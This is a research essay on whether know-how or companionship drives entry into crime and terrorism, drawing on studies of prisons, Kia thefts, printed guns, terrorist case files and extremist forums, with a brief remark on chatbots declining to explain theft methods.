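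That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. One of Damm and Gorinas's two most consistent results was for threats, and threatening someone takes no training. They answer that threats work better in groups, but they also say that oppositional norms often motivate such offences, which fits the identity explanation just as well. Criminal partnerships after release can't explain much either, since only 2 percent of the sample were later convicted of a crime committed with someone they had met in prison.

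Stevenson (2017), in *Breaking Bad*, ran a more direct test in Florida's juvenile facilities, again using chance differences between small groups passing through the same place. She measured how much criminal experience each young person's peers had, whether they belonged to gangs, and whether they were aggressive or came from unstable homes. Each measure corresponds to one explanation. If skills matter most, experienced peers should do the most harm. If networks matter most, gang ties should have an effect, but only where young people can meet again after release.

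In residential facilities, the peers who had an effect were the aggressive ones from unstable homes. Young people who had lived with them committed more crime after release and showed more aggression, impulsivity and hostility to society. The effect remained after Stevenson allowed for peers' criminal experience and gang membership, and it appeared among those whose homes were too far apart for them to see much of each other. In an earlier version, Stevenson also studied day schools for delinquents, whose pupils lived closer together. In those schools, peers with long records or gang connections did increase later offending, but only if they lived in the same city.

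Stevenson's tests therefore favour the spread of attitudes in residential facilities and networks in day schools, with little support for skill transfer in either. The evidence against skill transfer is the weakest, because a long record is a poor measure of ability. A boy with ten arrests may know a great deal about stealing cars, or he may get caught often because he lacks skill. The attitudes that spread also don't closely match Sutherland's definitions, since impulsivity is closer to a temperament than to a belief about breaking the law.

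Distance matters in adult prisons too. In Norway, the effect of peers on reoffending was due to those from the inmate's own municipality. Johnsen and Khoury also compared pairs of inmates who overlapped in a prison with pairs who passed through it a few months apart. Overlapping raised by 38 percent the chance that the two would later be charged in the same case. This is strong evidence that prison creates criminal partnerships, but they are rare. The increase is about 6 extra pairs in every 100,000. Since the average inmate overlapped with 189 others, that implies roughly one additional partnership for every 85 prison stays.

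Philippe's French results are the best evidence that cellmates pass on skills and contacts. Cellmates influenced drug and property crime but had little or no effect on violence, and prisoners tended to reoffend in their cellmates' home regions. A man who starts dealing in a cellmate's home region has probably gained an introduction there, although he may also have learned something about the trade. The prison studies can't separate knowledge from contacts any further, because a cellmate who explains the drug trade can usually also name a supplier. Evidence from videos and computer files is more useful for separating them, because these can pass on a technique to people who never meet.

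### Stolen Kias and Hyundais

An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its own key. Only 26 percent of 2015-model Hyundais and Kias sold in the United States had one as standard, compared with 96 percent of other makers' cars, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims. For years few thieves took advantage of this. Around the end of 2020, young people in Milwaukee learned how to steal the cars that lacked immobilisers, and some posted videos of themselves driving them. Police in the city recorded about 4,500 vehicle thefts in 2020 and about 10,500 in 2021, and Hyundais and Kias made up roughly two-thirds of the 2021 total.

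In the summer of 2022, videos demonstrating the method spread across the country on TikTok. The sheriff of Cook County, which includes Chicago, counted 642 thefts of Hyundais and Kias in the six weeks after 1 July, compared with 74 in the same weeks of 2021. Nationally, the insurance institute recorded 1.6 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicles of the two makes in the first half of 2020 and 11.2 in the first half of 2023.

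Existing thieves switching to easier cars can't explain most of this. Milwaukee had about 3,500 thefts of other makes in 2021 and at most 4,500 the year before, so switching could account for at most 1,000 or so of the 7,000 stolen Hyundais and Kias. We can't tell from the figures how many of the remaining thefts were by newcomers and how many were by existing thieves stealing more often, but police arrested many teenagers, including some too young to hold a driving licence.

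The timing suggests that the method drew teenagers in more than the challenge did, or at least that it was a necessary condition. Teenagers had enjoyed joyriding long before 2020, and the vulnerable cars had been on American streets for about a decade before people in Milwaukee found out how to steal them. Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007. Canadian teenagers could watch the same videos and feel the same urge to imitate them, but the method didn't work on their cars, and no comparable wave of thefts followed. When Hyundai and Kia began issuing a software fix in the United States in 2023, the insurance institute found theft claims 53 percent lower for cars that had it than for similar cars that didn't. Some of that difference could be due to the owners, since those who install a fix may also park more carefully.

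The social side mattered too. Many thieves drove the cars for fun, filmed themselves and then abandoned them, so an audience was often a larger part of the reward than money. A challenge can also spread theft without any instruction. In September 2021, pupils across the United States began stealing soap dispensers and other fittings from their schools, which they already knew how to do, and showing them off on TikTok under the name "devious licks". Schools in many states reported thefts within weeks, but nobody kept a national count, so we can't compare the size of this wave with that of the car thefts.

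Most likely, the method made the car thefts possible and the challenge made them popular. A dry written description of the flaw would probably have reached and excited fewer teenagers. It would still have been dangerous, because so many people could use it.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 an American company, Defense Distributed, put the files for a 3D-printed pistol online. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department had the company take them down, and copies have circulated ever since. Yet printed guns hardly appeared in crimes for several years, which suggests that lack of the files had not been the main obstacle. A download was free and showed only curiosity, while making a working gun took equipment, patience and a willingness to risk injury from an unreliable weapon. Most American criminals also had easier ways to get a better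 gun.

Use of printed guns grew later. Everytown for Gun Safety, an American gun-control group, collected figures from police in 20 cities, who recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. By then a community had formed around the files. An online network called Deterrence Dispensed released a more capable design in 2020, and its members tested one another's work, wrote guides and answered beginners' questions. Such help is much more like having a mentor than downloading a file is. Beginners could now learn some of the tacit knowledge that the 2013 files left out from people who had already made the mistakes.

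The community was not the only cause of the increase. Over the same years, printers became cheaper and better, police became more familiar with printed guns and so more likely to recognise them, and federal rules introduced in 2022 made rival kits harder to buy anonymously. The improved designs were also information, but the community produced and corrected them, so knowledge and community cannot be fully separated here.

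Those kits, which contained nearly finished parts, offer a better test of how much the difficulty of making a gun matters. Files for printed guns were free throughout the period, while kits cost money but required far less work. The ATF, the federal firearms agency, received reports of 1,629 suspected homemade guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, and kits appear to account for most of them. Many people evidently wanted an untraceable gun, and they turned to homemade ones in large numbers when the work became easy, years after the information had become free.

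People with a strong enough motive tolerate more difficulty. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 carried several homemade weapons, some with printed parts, and wanted to prove that such weapons worked. They jammed repeatedly, and he failed to get into the building but killed two people outside it. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance fighters also made printed guns, but they had workshops and comrades and were fighting a war. In both places strict controls made ordinary guns hard to get, so design files for printed guns were more useful there than in most of the United States.

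### Social media and attacks on minorities

Attacks on refugees and ethnic minorities usually require no special technique. If social media increases them, it must do so by changing what people want, what they think others approve of, or how easily they find companions. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz tested this in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), using data on more than 3,000 anti-refugee incidents across Germany between 2015 and early 2017.

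Müller and Schwarz began with the Facebook page of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing party that opposed admitting refugees. The number of posts about refugees on the page changed from week to week for the whole country, but some towns had many more Facebook users than others. To measure general Facebook use, they counted local followers of the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with no particular political following. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in otherwise similar towns.

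The link between online hostility and attacks could by itself reflect news events that angered Facebook users. So Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet connection failed, and found that the link largely disappeared. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a technical fault should not affect how people feel about refugees. An outage might also make it harder for local people to publicise an attack, but that is unlikely to explain everything, since the record of attacks also drew on newspapers and police reports.

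*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and colleagues, uses an accident of university enrolment to study the effect of social media on hate crime. Russia's largest social network, VKontakte, began in 2006 among people who had studied at Saint Petersburg State University at the same time as its founder. Cities that happened to have sent more students in his year than in the years just before and after adopted the network earlier, and their lead lasted. Apart from that lead, these cities had no obvious reason to differ from others in hate crime.

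More use of the network led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist parties had already done well before it existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators than for crimes with one, as one would expect if the network helped people with similar views find each other and act together. Bursztyn and colleagues also ran a survey that let respondents express hostility without admitting it individually, and found that social media had made young and less educated people more xenophobic. Coordination and persuasion both seem to have contributed to the rise in hate crime.

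The Russian result fits the multiplicative model well. The network made it easier for people interested in violence to meet, which led to attacks where there were many such people but made no measurable difference where there were few. The crimes in both countries required no technical instructions, so withholding that information would have prevented few if any of them.

### When information is enough

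Comparing the stolen cars with the printed guns suggests that information alone matters most when the task is easy. Almost any teenager could follow the videos, and thefts jumped within weeks, whereas far fewer people could use the gun files, and crimes with printed guns remained rare for years. But these are only two cases, and they differ in more than difficulty. A joyride offers immediate fun and an audience, while an American who wants a gun has plenty of other ways to get one. The gun kits are better evidence for the claim, because the work became easier while the product and the country stayed the same.

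However, the claim fails for the easiest acts. Throwing a stone at a refugee hostel is easier than stealing any car, but instructions for it add nothing because everyone already knows how. Technical information has its largest effect on acts that many people already want to commit and that are simple once explained but not obvious beforehand. The Kia method met these conditions, but few acts do, which may be why such sudden waves are uncommon.

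Simple information can also fail because nobody takes it in. Philippe's *Learning by doing* examines a French reform that sharply raised sentences for a particular kind of reoffending. Publicity about the change had no effect on crime in the short run. People who had experienced the new sentences first-hand later committed fewer of the offences concerned, and their co-defendants learned from the experience too, but their other criminal associates didn't. Offenders have little wish to read about punishment and might pay closer attention to a technique, but the findings still give reason to doubt that people learn a fact just because it has been published.

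For harder tasks, however, a count of crimes soon after publication can understate the eventual harm. In the printed-gun community, information has become more useful years after its release, because other people test it, correct it and help beginners through their failures. A chatbot that could give that kind of help to someone working alone would also make an early count too low.

A chatbot's refusal to explain a shortcut like the one in Milwaukee would be most valuable while few people knew the method, and would lose most of its value once millions had watched the videos. The national wave of thefts came about a year and a half after the first wave in Milwaukee. During most of that time, a chatbot that explained the flaw to anyone who asked could have started the national wave sooner.

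## Case files of convicted terrorists and attackers

Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, collected the biographies of 172 jihadists from trial records, press reports and other public sources for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). Friendship played a part in about two-thirds of the decisions to join for which he had enough information, and kinship in a smaller share. The Hamburg students who helped carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, were friends before they went to Afghanistan. Sageman saw little sign of recruiters winning over strangers. More often, friends persuaded one another to join and then looked for an organisation that would take them.

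Sageman had no comparison group, however. Friends also join armies, churches and football clubs together, and a fair test would include men who had jihadist friends but did not join them. He also studied members of organisations, and people rarely join an organisation without meeting a member. His sample would mostly have missed a man who read propaganda at home and attacked alone.

Geography gives his conclusion some indirect support. Hamid and Ariza report in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* that 45 percent of Belgium's foreign fighters (people who leave to join an armed group abroad) came from Brussels, which has 17 percent of the population, and that most of those came from a few neighbourhoods. Propaganda was just as easy to find online in the rest of Belgium. Part of the gap exists because Belgium's young Muslims live disproportionately in Brussels, but that can't easily explain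 why most of the city's fighters came from a few neighbourhoods. In *Online Radicalisation*, Herath and Whittaker cite similar research on 99 German foreign fighters, in which networks of friends were a better explanation of who went than online radicalisation or poor integration.

Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues compared many possible causes of radicalisation in *Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (2021), a meta-analysis of 127 studies. Income, education and other social characteristics were fairly weakly related to radicalisation. Factors familiar from research on ordinary crime, such as low self-control, thrill-seeking and deviant peers, were more strongly related to it. But many of the studies measured radical opinions among people who would never attack anyone, and researchers rarely asked whether respondents knew how to mount an attack. The meta-analysis therefore supports the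 view that companions matter, but it did not test whether they matter more than knowledge.

### What British offenders learned online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, came closer to such a test. The study coded press reports and court documents on 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom, or died carrying it out, between 1990 and 2014. About 89 percent were jihadists and 11 percent belonged to the extreme right, according to a summary of the same title from VOX-Pol, the research network behind the project. Only half had planned an attack, while the others had raised money, spread propaganda or helped in other ways.

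Of the 223, 54 percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and from 2012 onwards the figure was 76 percent. Looking something up doesn't mean the person would have been stuck without it. One in ten had gone online to overcome a particular obstacle in planning an attack, which is closer to a bottleneck. These figures are probably too low, because the coders had to record "no" whenever their sources didn't mention a behaviour.

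People with harder tasks were more likely to learn online. Gill and colleagues report that, among people who plotted an attack, those who chose bombs were 3.34 times as likely to have learned online as those who didn't. People planning arson or unarmed assaults were less likely to have done so. Plotters with government targets were 4.5 times as likely to have learned online as those with civilian targets. Members of the extreme right were 3.39 times as likely to have done so as members of the jihadist movement, perhaps because British right-wing extremists had fewer potential accomplices nearby.

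These multiples are odds ratios, which can make differences look larger than they are. If 40 percent of the other plotters had learned online (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 3.34 would mean that 69 percent of the bombers had.

The result for lone actors is less clear. In the body of their article, Gill and colleagues put the odds of online learning 2.64 times higher for lone actors than for cell members, and they reason that a cell can pool its members' skills. Their abstract instead links acting within a cell to more online learning, but their conclusion matches the body, so they probably meant that version. Among American supporters of Islamic State, however, lone actors were less likely to have prepared online, apparently because several attacked on impulse.

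Gill and colleagues found that people who had learned online were 4.39 times more likely to have dealt with fellow extremists face to face. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the internet replaced companions. The researchers suggest that plotters divided their activities, so that they might discuss in person whether a target was legitimate and look up technical information online.

Uneven press coverage alone could also produce this pattern. Suppose half the cases are well documented and half are not. Online learning and face-to-face contact each turn up in 80 percent of the well-documented cases and in 20 percent of the others, and within each half the two are unrelated. Pooling the halves would still give an odds ratio of about 4.5, slightly more than Gill and colleagues found. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how unevenly the press covered the real cases. Confidential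 files give better evidence that online and offline contact go together.

### Prison assessments in England and Wales

When someone goes to prison in England or Wales for an extremist offence, a psychologist or probation officer writes a risk assessment, usually after interviewing the prisoner and reading restricted files. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall used these reports in *Online radicalisation* to classify 235 people who held extremist views before entering prison. They judged that 12 percent had radicalised mainly online, 40 percent mainly offline, and 48 percent through both.

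The assessors also rated each prisoner's commitment to a cause, intent to cause serious harm and capability to do so at the time of the offence. The online group scored lowest on all three. Prisoners influenced both online and offline scored highest on commitment and intent, while those who had radicalised offline scored highest on capability. Kenyon and colleagues take this as a sign that offline contacts provide the knowledge, skills and networks needed for violence.

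The capability rating can't separate those three things, though, because it covers personal skills, access to networks, money and equipment, and criminal history. The offline group was more likely than the mixed group to have previous convictions. The assessors also knew what each prisoner had done, so someone whose only crime was posting propaganda may have looked less capable. Of the 29 people in the online group, 12 had committed their offence entirely online. Police may also have arrested members of this group earlier, before they had time to meet anyone or acquire skills.

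In *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) extended the data to 437 people and found that online radicalisation had become the most common route, at 59 percent, among the 64 sentenced between 2019 and 2021. The pandemic may have contributed, though at most about a third of the 64 were sentenced after the first lockdown began. Among people who had planned or carried out an attack, those radicalised online were still the least likely to get past the planning stage.

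In *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning or committing an attack* (2025), Schumann, Kenyon and Binder studied 377 of these prisoners who had some relevant online activity. Of these, 109 had planned or committed an attack. The share was 86 percent among the 33 who had looked up targets or methods but had not communicated with other extremists online, 30 percent among those who had only read about ideology, and 21 percent among those who had spread propaganda or talked with sympathisers.

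The three groups did not differ significantly in commitment or intent, so this appears to be the best evidence in the case files that technical information matters more than community. But someone who has already decided to attack will naturally look up targets and methods, and prosecutors use those searches to prove planning, so the 86 percent figure could arise even if the information helped nobody.

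The coding adds to the uncertainty. Schumann and colleagues put anyone who communicated with extremists online into the active group, including 48 people who had also looked up tactical information. Counting those 48, 81 people sought such information. Between about 35 and 94 percent of the 81 could have planned or committed an attack, depending on how many of the 48 were plotters.

### Plots that succeeded and plots that failed

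Hamid and Ariza compared the outcomes of 245 jihadist attacks or plots, involving 439 people, in Australia, the United States and six European countries from 2014 through 2020. Police and security services thwarted 152 of the plots, and 93 went ahead. Using official statements, court files, press reports and 40 interviews, Hamid and Ariza judged that 54 percent of the perpetrators had radicalised mostly offline and 18 percent mostly online. The rest had radicalised both online and offline, had no known social contact, or could not be classified.

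Twenty-nine percent of the offline group completed their attacks, compared with 12 percent of the online group. The report's headline claim of a threefold difference compares ratios of completed to thwarted attacks, which makes the gap look larger. Police already knew of more people in the offline group but stopped a smaller share of them before they could attack. Hamid and Ariza suspect that people in the online group gave themselves away by socializing online. Several had asked for help on social media and received a reply from an informant or an undercover officer.

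The difference in deaths was much greater. Attackers from the offline group killed 370 people and those from the online group killed seven, partly because the offline group was larger and succeeded more often. Among people who completed an attack, the average was 5.4 deaths per attacker in the offline group and 0.8 in the online group. But only nine people in the online group completed an attack. One more who killed 86 people, as the lorry driver in Nice did in 2016, would have made the online average higher than the offline one.

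Whether people attacked alone or together made a large difference as well:

| How they radicalised | Completed when alone | Completed when in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly offline | 60% | 19% |
| Mostly online | 18% | 5% |

People who acted with others were far easier to stop, presumably because each extra person may talk, attract attention or turn out to be an informant. About three-quarters of the offline group acted with others, compared with half of the online group, so the overall completion rates understate the difference between the two groups. If half of the offline group had also acted alone, about 40 percent of that group would have completed their attacks instead of 29 percent.

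Companions can therefore help create an attacker and later help get him caught. The attackers most likely to succeed had radicalised among other people and then acted alone. Of those who did so and completed an attack, 35 percent had friends or relatives who were radicalised, about a quarter were foreign fighters, and most had been in prison or had a criminal record. The multiplicative model of entry includes the members a group recruits but leaves out the plots that fail because of those members.

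### Training abroad

Training camps offer the closest thing in these files to a test of whether practical skill matters. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer studied jihadist plots in the West between 1990 and 2010. Plots that included a veteran of fighting or training abroad were about one and a half times as likely to go ahead as other plots, and about twice as likely to kill. He also estimated that no more than about one in nine foreign fighters came home to attack, so most people who gained such skills never used them in the West.

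Hamid and Ariza found no such advantage in the later period. Foreign fighters completed 29 percent of their attacks, and everyone else completed 28 percent. Only long training seemed to help. Fighters who had spent more than a year in a training location completed 44 percent, compared with about 20 percent for those who had spent less than a month. The database contains only 66 foreign fighters, so these last two figures come from few people, and those who stayed longest may have been the most committed to begin with.

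The disagreement is probably partly due to a change in attackers' methods. Al-Qaeda's followers often tried to build bombs, whereas many of Islamic State's used knives or vehicles, for which training at a camp is of little use. This fits the pattern in the car thefts and printed guns, where instruction was more useful for harder tasks.

Two British attacks illustrate the value of training, but a third shows that it doesn't guarantee success. Two of the four men who bombed London on 7 July 2005, killing 52 people, had trained in Pakistan. In 2007 two men who had researched bomb-making online attacked London and Glasgow airport. Although one of them was an engineer, the attacks killed no one but him. Michael Kenney, who studies how terrorists learn, has argued that online instructions can't replace practical training. But two weeks after the 2005 bombings, another group whose leader had also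 trained in Pakistan tried to repeat them, and all of its bombs failed.

Even if training helped, the camps gave recruits more than skill. Recruits also spent months among people who approved of killing, and some left with orders and a contact to report to. Comparing veterans with others therefore can't separate the effect of technique from the effect of community.

### Lone actors and the people around them

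Lone actors are the main challenge to the view that community limits entry into terrorism more than knowledge does, because they attack without a group's direct help. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone actors in the United States and Europe. About 53 percent were socially isolated, and 46 percent had learned something about their method of attack online. If socially isolated people can become terrorists using information they find online, access to information might be the more important limit.

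In 79 percent of the 119 cases, however, other people knew of the offender's extremist ideology, and in 64 percent the offender had told family or friends that he intended to do something violent. Nearly half of the offenders had met members of a wider political movement in person, and 35 percent had been in touch with members online.

People who know about a plan don't necessarily support it. A mother who hears that her son wants to kill someone may be horrified, and Gill, Horgan and Deckert's figure doesn't distinguish her from a friend who encourages him. Contact with a movement is the better measure of community, and the researchers found no in-person contact for about half of the sample, though press reports may have missed some. But the sample also includes pairs who acted together and some people directed or supported by a larger group, which makes lone actors look more connected than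 they would under a stricter definition.

Herath and Whittaker looked beyond lone actors and grouped 231 American supporters of Islamic State by how they behaved online and offline. The largest cluster, with 103 people, dealt with other extremists in both settings. Another 63 relied more on the internet, and 27 had mostly offline contacts but still used the internet to plan. The remaining 38, or 16 percent, had little contact with other extremists online or offline. One of them stabbed two people at a shopping centre in Minnesota with hardly any sign of planning. Another allegedly travelled to Libya to join the group after watching its videos, without having dealt with any member.

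An attacker can therefore act without companions, but hardly any act without other people's ideas. In 2010 Roshonara Choudhry, a student in London, stabbed the member of Parliament Stephen Timms. She told police that an online video of a preacher had made her understand that women too had a duty to fight. The video gave her what Sutherland called a definition favourable to breaking the law, from a man she had never met. Sutherland thought that films and newspapers did little to start people on crime, and Choudhry's case is a clear exception. By Gill and colleagues' count, 14 percent of the British sample had chosen violence after seeing something online, though for many of them it may have been only the last in a long series of influences.

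Choudhry needed no technical instructions, which is common among people who act with no social contact at all. Hamid and Ariza identified eight people whose only known influence was online propaganda. All eight completed their attacks, and none killed anyone. In *Lone Actor Terrorism* (2022), Binder, Kenyon and Baker-Beall argue that the circumstances that produce a lone actor may also limit what he can do. Someone with few connections has nobody to stop or report him, but also nobody to lend him money, correct his mistakes or keep him motivated through a long project.

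One terrible exception is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 after preparing largely alone for years. He built a large bomb without a teacher. He spent a long time reading and writing online among people who shared his hostility to Islam, but none of them is known to have helped with the attack. People like Breivik are a tiny share of lone actors but cause a large share of the deaths from lone-actor attacks.

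### Who is missing from the files

Every dataset here leaves out people who thought about an attack and gave up. If most of them gave up because they didn't know how to proceed, lack of knowledge would be a severe bottleneck, but the files would contain almost no evidence of it. The same is true if they gave up because they had nobody to encourage them. The files can show what knowledge and encouragement convicted plotters and dead attackers had, but not which of these the others gave up for lack of.

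Police work also distorts the comparison between online and offline plots. If police stop 80 of 100 online plotters and 50 of 100 offline plotters with identical skills, 20 online attacks and 50 offline attacks go ahead, and the online group looks much less competent. Completion rates therefore depend on how visible plotters are to police as well as how capable they are. Kenyon and colleagues note that Whittaker had earlier found a similar gap among the 231 American supporters of Islamic State: those who used the internet were less likely to achieve their aims than those who stayed offline.

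The eight isolated attackers in Hamid and Ariza's database show the opposite distortion. All eight completed their attacks, probably because a man who talks to nobody comes to official attention only once he attacks, so his failed or abandoned plans go unrecorded. Their completion rate therefore doesn't show that isolation guarantees success.

Herath and Whittaker counted undercover agents as fellow extremists if the suspect believed they were. That makes sense for studying what suspects wanted, but it overstates how much real community they had. Some suspects who lacked both accomplices and skills might have done nothing if the government had not supplied a companion.

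Researchers also disagree about what counts as online radicalisation. Hamid and Ariza cite data from START, an American research centre, in which 52 percent of people who had planned or completed an attack in the United States had radicalised online, nearly three times their own figure. The START data cover many ideologies and only one country, and the researchers used different rules, so the source of the gap is unclear. A change in the law also affects the prison data. Since 2006 British prosecutors have been able to charge people with spreading terrorist publications, so the data include people who may never have intended to attack anyone.

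### Teenagers and attackers without a clear ideology

Younger offenders rely more on the internet. In Hamid and Ariza's database, 38 percent of minors had radicalised mostly online, compared with 15 percent of adults. Half of the minors who had radicalised offline had been drawn in by a family member.

Teenagers have since become more prominent. Peter Neumann, of King's College London, found that 38 of the 58 suspects in 27 Islamic State-linked cases in Europe from October 2023 into 2024 were aged 13 to 19. The large datasets contain few such teenagers. In the sample that Schumann and colleagues published in 2025, the average age was 28, and the latest assessments dated from 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available.

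Ideologically mixed cases fit the existing categories even less well. In the year to March 2025, Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, received 8,778 referrals. More than a third concerned children aged 11 to 15, and officials identified no ideology in more than half of all referrals. But a referral only shows that someone such as a teacher or police officer was worried, and very few of these children will attack anyone.

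In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. Prevent, the UK's counter-radicalisation programme, had considered his case three times. He had collected material on massacres and genocides and possessed an al-Qaeda manual, but prosecutors found no political or religious cause behind the attack. Although the manual shows an interest in technical information, he used a knife, which required none. Police found no group that had encouraged him.

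Other young people belong to a group, but one with little ideology. In 2025 the FBI said it had more than 250 investigations connected to 764, an online network whose members push children into self-harm and sometimes violence, and reward one another with status for doing so. Because most members never meet in person, a researcher who looked only for political beliefs or face-to-face friendships could classify one of them as isolated, even if he regularly spent time online with people who approved of cruelty.

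## What members of extremist forums learn from one another

Forum members write their posts before any arrest, and most never attack anyone. The posts therefore cover some people missing from the case files, and they record what newcomers asked for in their own words.

Most researchers copy, or "scrape", public forum pages. Occasionally a leak provides more, as in 2019, when someone published the database of Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017, including its members' private messages. Nobody can read millions of posts, so researchers often use software that counts words from a list of group slang, or a language model that rates how hostile each message is. To learn which users became violent, they have to connect usernames to real people, which is slow and keeps those samples small.

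### What newcomers want

The forum Fascist Forge opened in 2018 to replace Iron March and lasted, with one interruption, until early 2020. In *Fascist Aspirants*, Lee and Knott studied 354 posts in which newcomers introduced themselves. About 49 percent said they wanted to talk to or meet other fascists, and the same share wanted to learn more about fascism. Eighteen percent hoped for activism, such as forming a local group, and 7 percent offered to teach. Many gave more than one reason, and some gave none.

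Newcomers to Fascist Forge learned mostly ideology in its public areas. Established members sent them to a reading list, quizzed them on it and set an entrance exam. Lee and Knott compared the forum with a "community of practice", in which novices learn a craft by working alongside experienced members. The British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun had worked this way, with novices watching veterans preach in the street before trying it themselves. Fascist Forge gave newcomers plenty of behaviour to imitate but little mentoring. More mentoring may have taken place in a private members' area, which Lee and Knott didn't enter because they would have had to pose as recruits.

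Other forums also test newcomers on belief. In *Between Suspicion and Selection*, David and Risius compared a white supremacist forum with one for incels, or "involuntary celibates", men who see themselves as shut out of sex and relationships and often blame women for it. The incel forum greys out a newcomer's username until he has written 500 posts. Members abuse him during that time, partly to drive out infiltrators, but ease off if he shows a deep interest in the ideology. Members of the white supremacist forum warmly welcome recruits who share their aims and whom they accept as white. Forum members mostly have to decide whether someone belongs, whereas Shover's burglars chose newcomers for toughness or discretion because they would have to rely on them during a crime.

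Incels' own accounts also emphasise belonging. *Why I Took the Blackpill (2026)* collected 60 threads in which forum members described how they took "the black pill", the belief that looks fixed at birth decide whether a man will find love. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking (2026)* summarises such accounts as starting with isolation and worries about appearance, moving to a sudden realisation, often after watching YouTube videos, and ending with feelings of liberation, clarity and belonging. Men who stayed told these conversion stories to fellow believers, so the stories probably make the change sound neater than it was.

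### Whether forums change people or collect them

Selection and influence are hard to tell apart on forums too. De Kock and Hovy (2024), in *Investigating radicalisation indicators in online extremist communities*, examined 7.4 million posts by 139,090 users of eight anti-women forums. They measured hostility with a list of 424 words and phrases common in these communities. On five of the forums, the users who became most hostile fell into two groups, one that reached that level within ten days of joining and another that took between 100 and 1,000 days.

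Some users therefore seem to arrive hostile, and others seem to become hostile after joining. But newcomers' scores would also rise as they learned the forum's slang, even if their opinions stayed the same. Most users didn't stay long enough to learn much. On half of the forums, more than 60 percent of users wrote fewer than five posts.

*The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tracked what 195 of the most active members of r/incels, a section of Reddit, wrote elsewhere on the site. After their first message in r/incels, their writing elsewhere became more toxic on average, meaning more likely to drive other people out of a discussion. Hate speech rose in the posts they started but fell in their comments on other people's posts. They also shifted from entertainment and gaming towards social issues, whose share of their posts rose by 85 percent. Even before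 joining, however, their writing was more toxic than that of Reddit users who never took part in r/incels.

Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying the Extremes*, scored posts by 82 frequent users of incel forums and 100 other Reddit users for extremist traits taken from psychological questionnaires. The incels' scores rose over the year before they joined the forums, then levelled off or rose only slightly.

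The two results can both be correct. Suppose a man's hostility score is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four quarters before he joins, and stays at 4 for the following year. His average rises from 2.5 to 4, although he hasn't changed since joining. A before-and-after comparison of averages, like the one Bertani and colleagues made, can't rule this out. But people often read a forum for months before posting, so the forum could have caused some of the earlier rise.

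There is some evidence that members change after joining. *Close to Human-Level Agreement (2024)* used a language model to label posts on an incel forum and found that individual users' posts became more violent over time. Selection probably explains much of the difference between members and other people, but forums may also have some influence.

Even a good prediction of who will join does little to identify who is dangerous, because future members are rare and attackers are rarer. The best model that Bertani and colleagues built was right about 90 percent of the time when half of the people in the test were future incels. In their full data, non-members outnumbered these incels by about 1,500 to one. At the same error rates, the model would correctly flag about 173 future members and wrongly flag about 25,000 other people.

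### How much of the talk is about technique

Scrivens, Osuna and colleagues made the most direct measurement by labelling 2,000 posts from the open sections of each of two forums, Iron March and Fascist Forge. They summarised the work for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology.

| Content | Iron March | Fascist Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist ideology | 30.5% | 77.9% |
| Personal grievances | 0.7% | 9.75% |
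| Preparing for or encouraging violence | 7.65% | 44.95% |
| Requests for technical expertise (part of the row above) | 0% | 0.95% |

The first three rows are sums of narrower categories, so a post that attacked two minorities may count twice. Even so, the gap is very large. Fascist Forge had 19 requests for expertise, and adding questions about targets, illegal materials and avoiding the police brings the total to only 39, or about 2 percent.

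Posts on Stormfront, a much larger white supremacist forum, show the same imbalance. For GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022), Scrivens analysed 3,000 posts and applied 2,933 labels for ideology, 243 for personal grievances and three for requests for technical expertise. All three requests came from users with a history of violence, but three posts are too few to support any conclusion.

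Members of these forums evidently spend far more time on why violence is justified than on how to carry it out. Technique can still matter to the few who attack, because someone who argues about ideology every day may need a technical answer only once. The coders also counted requests for expertise but had no category for supplying it, or for status or friendship. A manual that thousands of people downloaded without asking a question would therefore barely appear in the counts. A cautious extremist would also ask for technical help in private.

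Lee and Knott cite Anne Stenersen's research on a bomb-making course that al-Qaeda tried to run through online forums, with an instructor to answer questions. The course was meant to reproduce part of what al-Qaeda's training camps had offered, and it suggests that the organisers didn't think written instructions were enough.

In *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared 26 people who went on to take right-wing extremist action with 48 who held similar views but didn't act. Across 119,473 posts, talk of violent action, planning and logistics distinguished the two groups, but ideological or hateful content did not. They conclude that theories of extremism should pay more attention to how people acquire the "know-how" and capability to act.

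This is the strongest evidence from online posts for the importance of knowledge, but as with the British prisoners' online searches, the decision to act may have come first. The study also can't show that ideology was unnecessary. All 74 people held extremist views, so those views could hardly explain why only some of them acted, but they may still have been necessary.

### Violent users post less

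*Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) reviews several years of research on 99 Stormfront users. A former extremist had told the researchers which users he knew to have been violent. The violent users posted much less than the others and tended to stop sooner. The non-violent users wrote more about ideology and made more attempts to stir others to violence.

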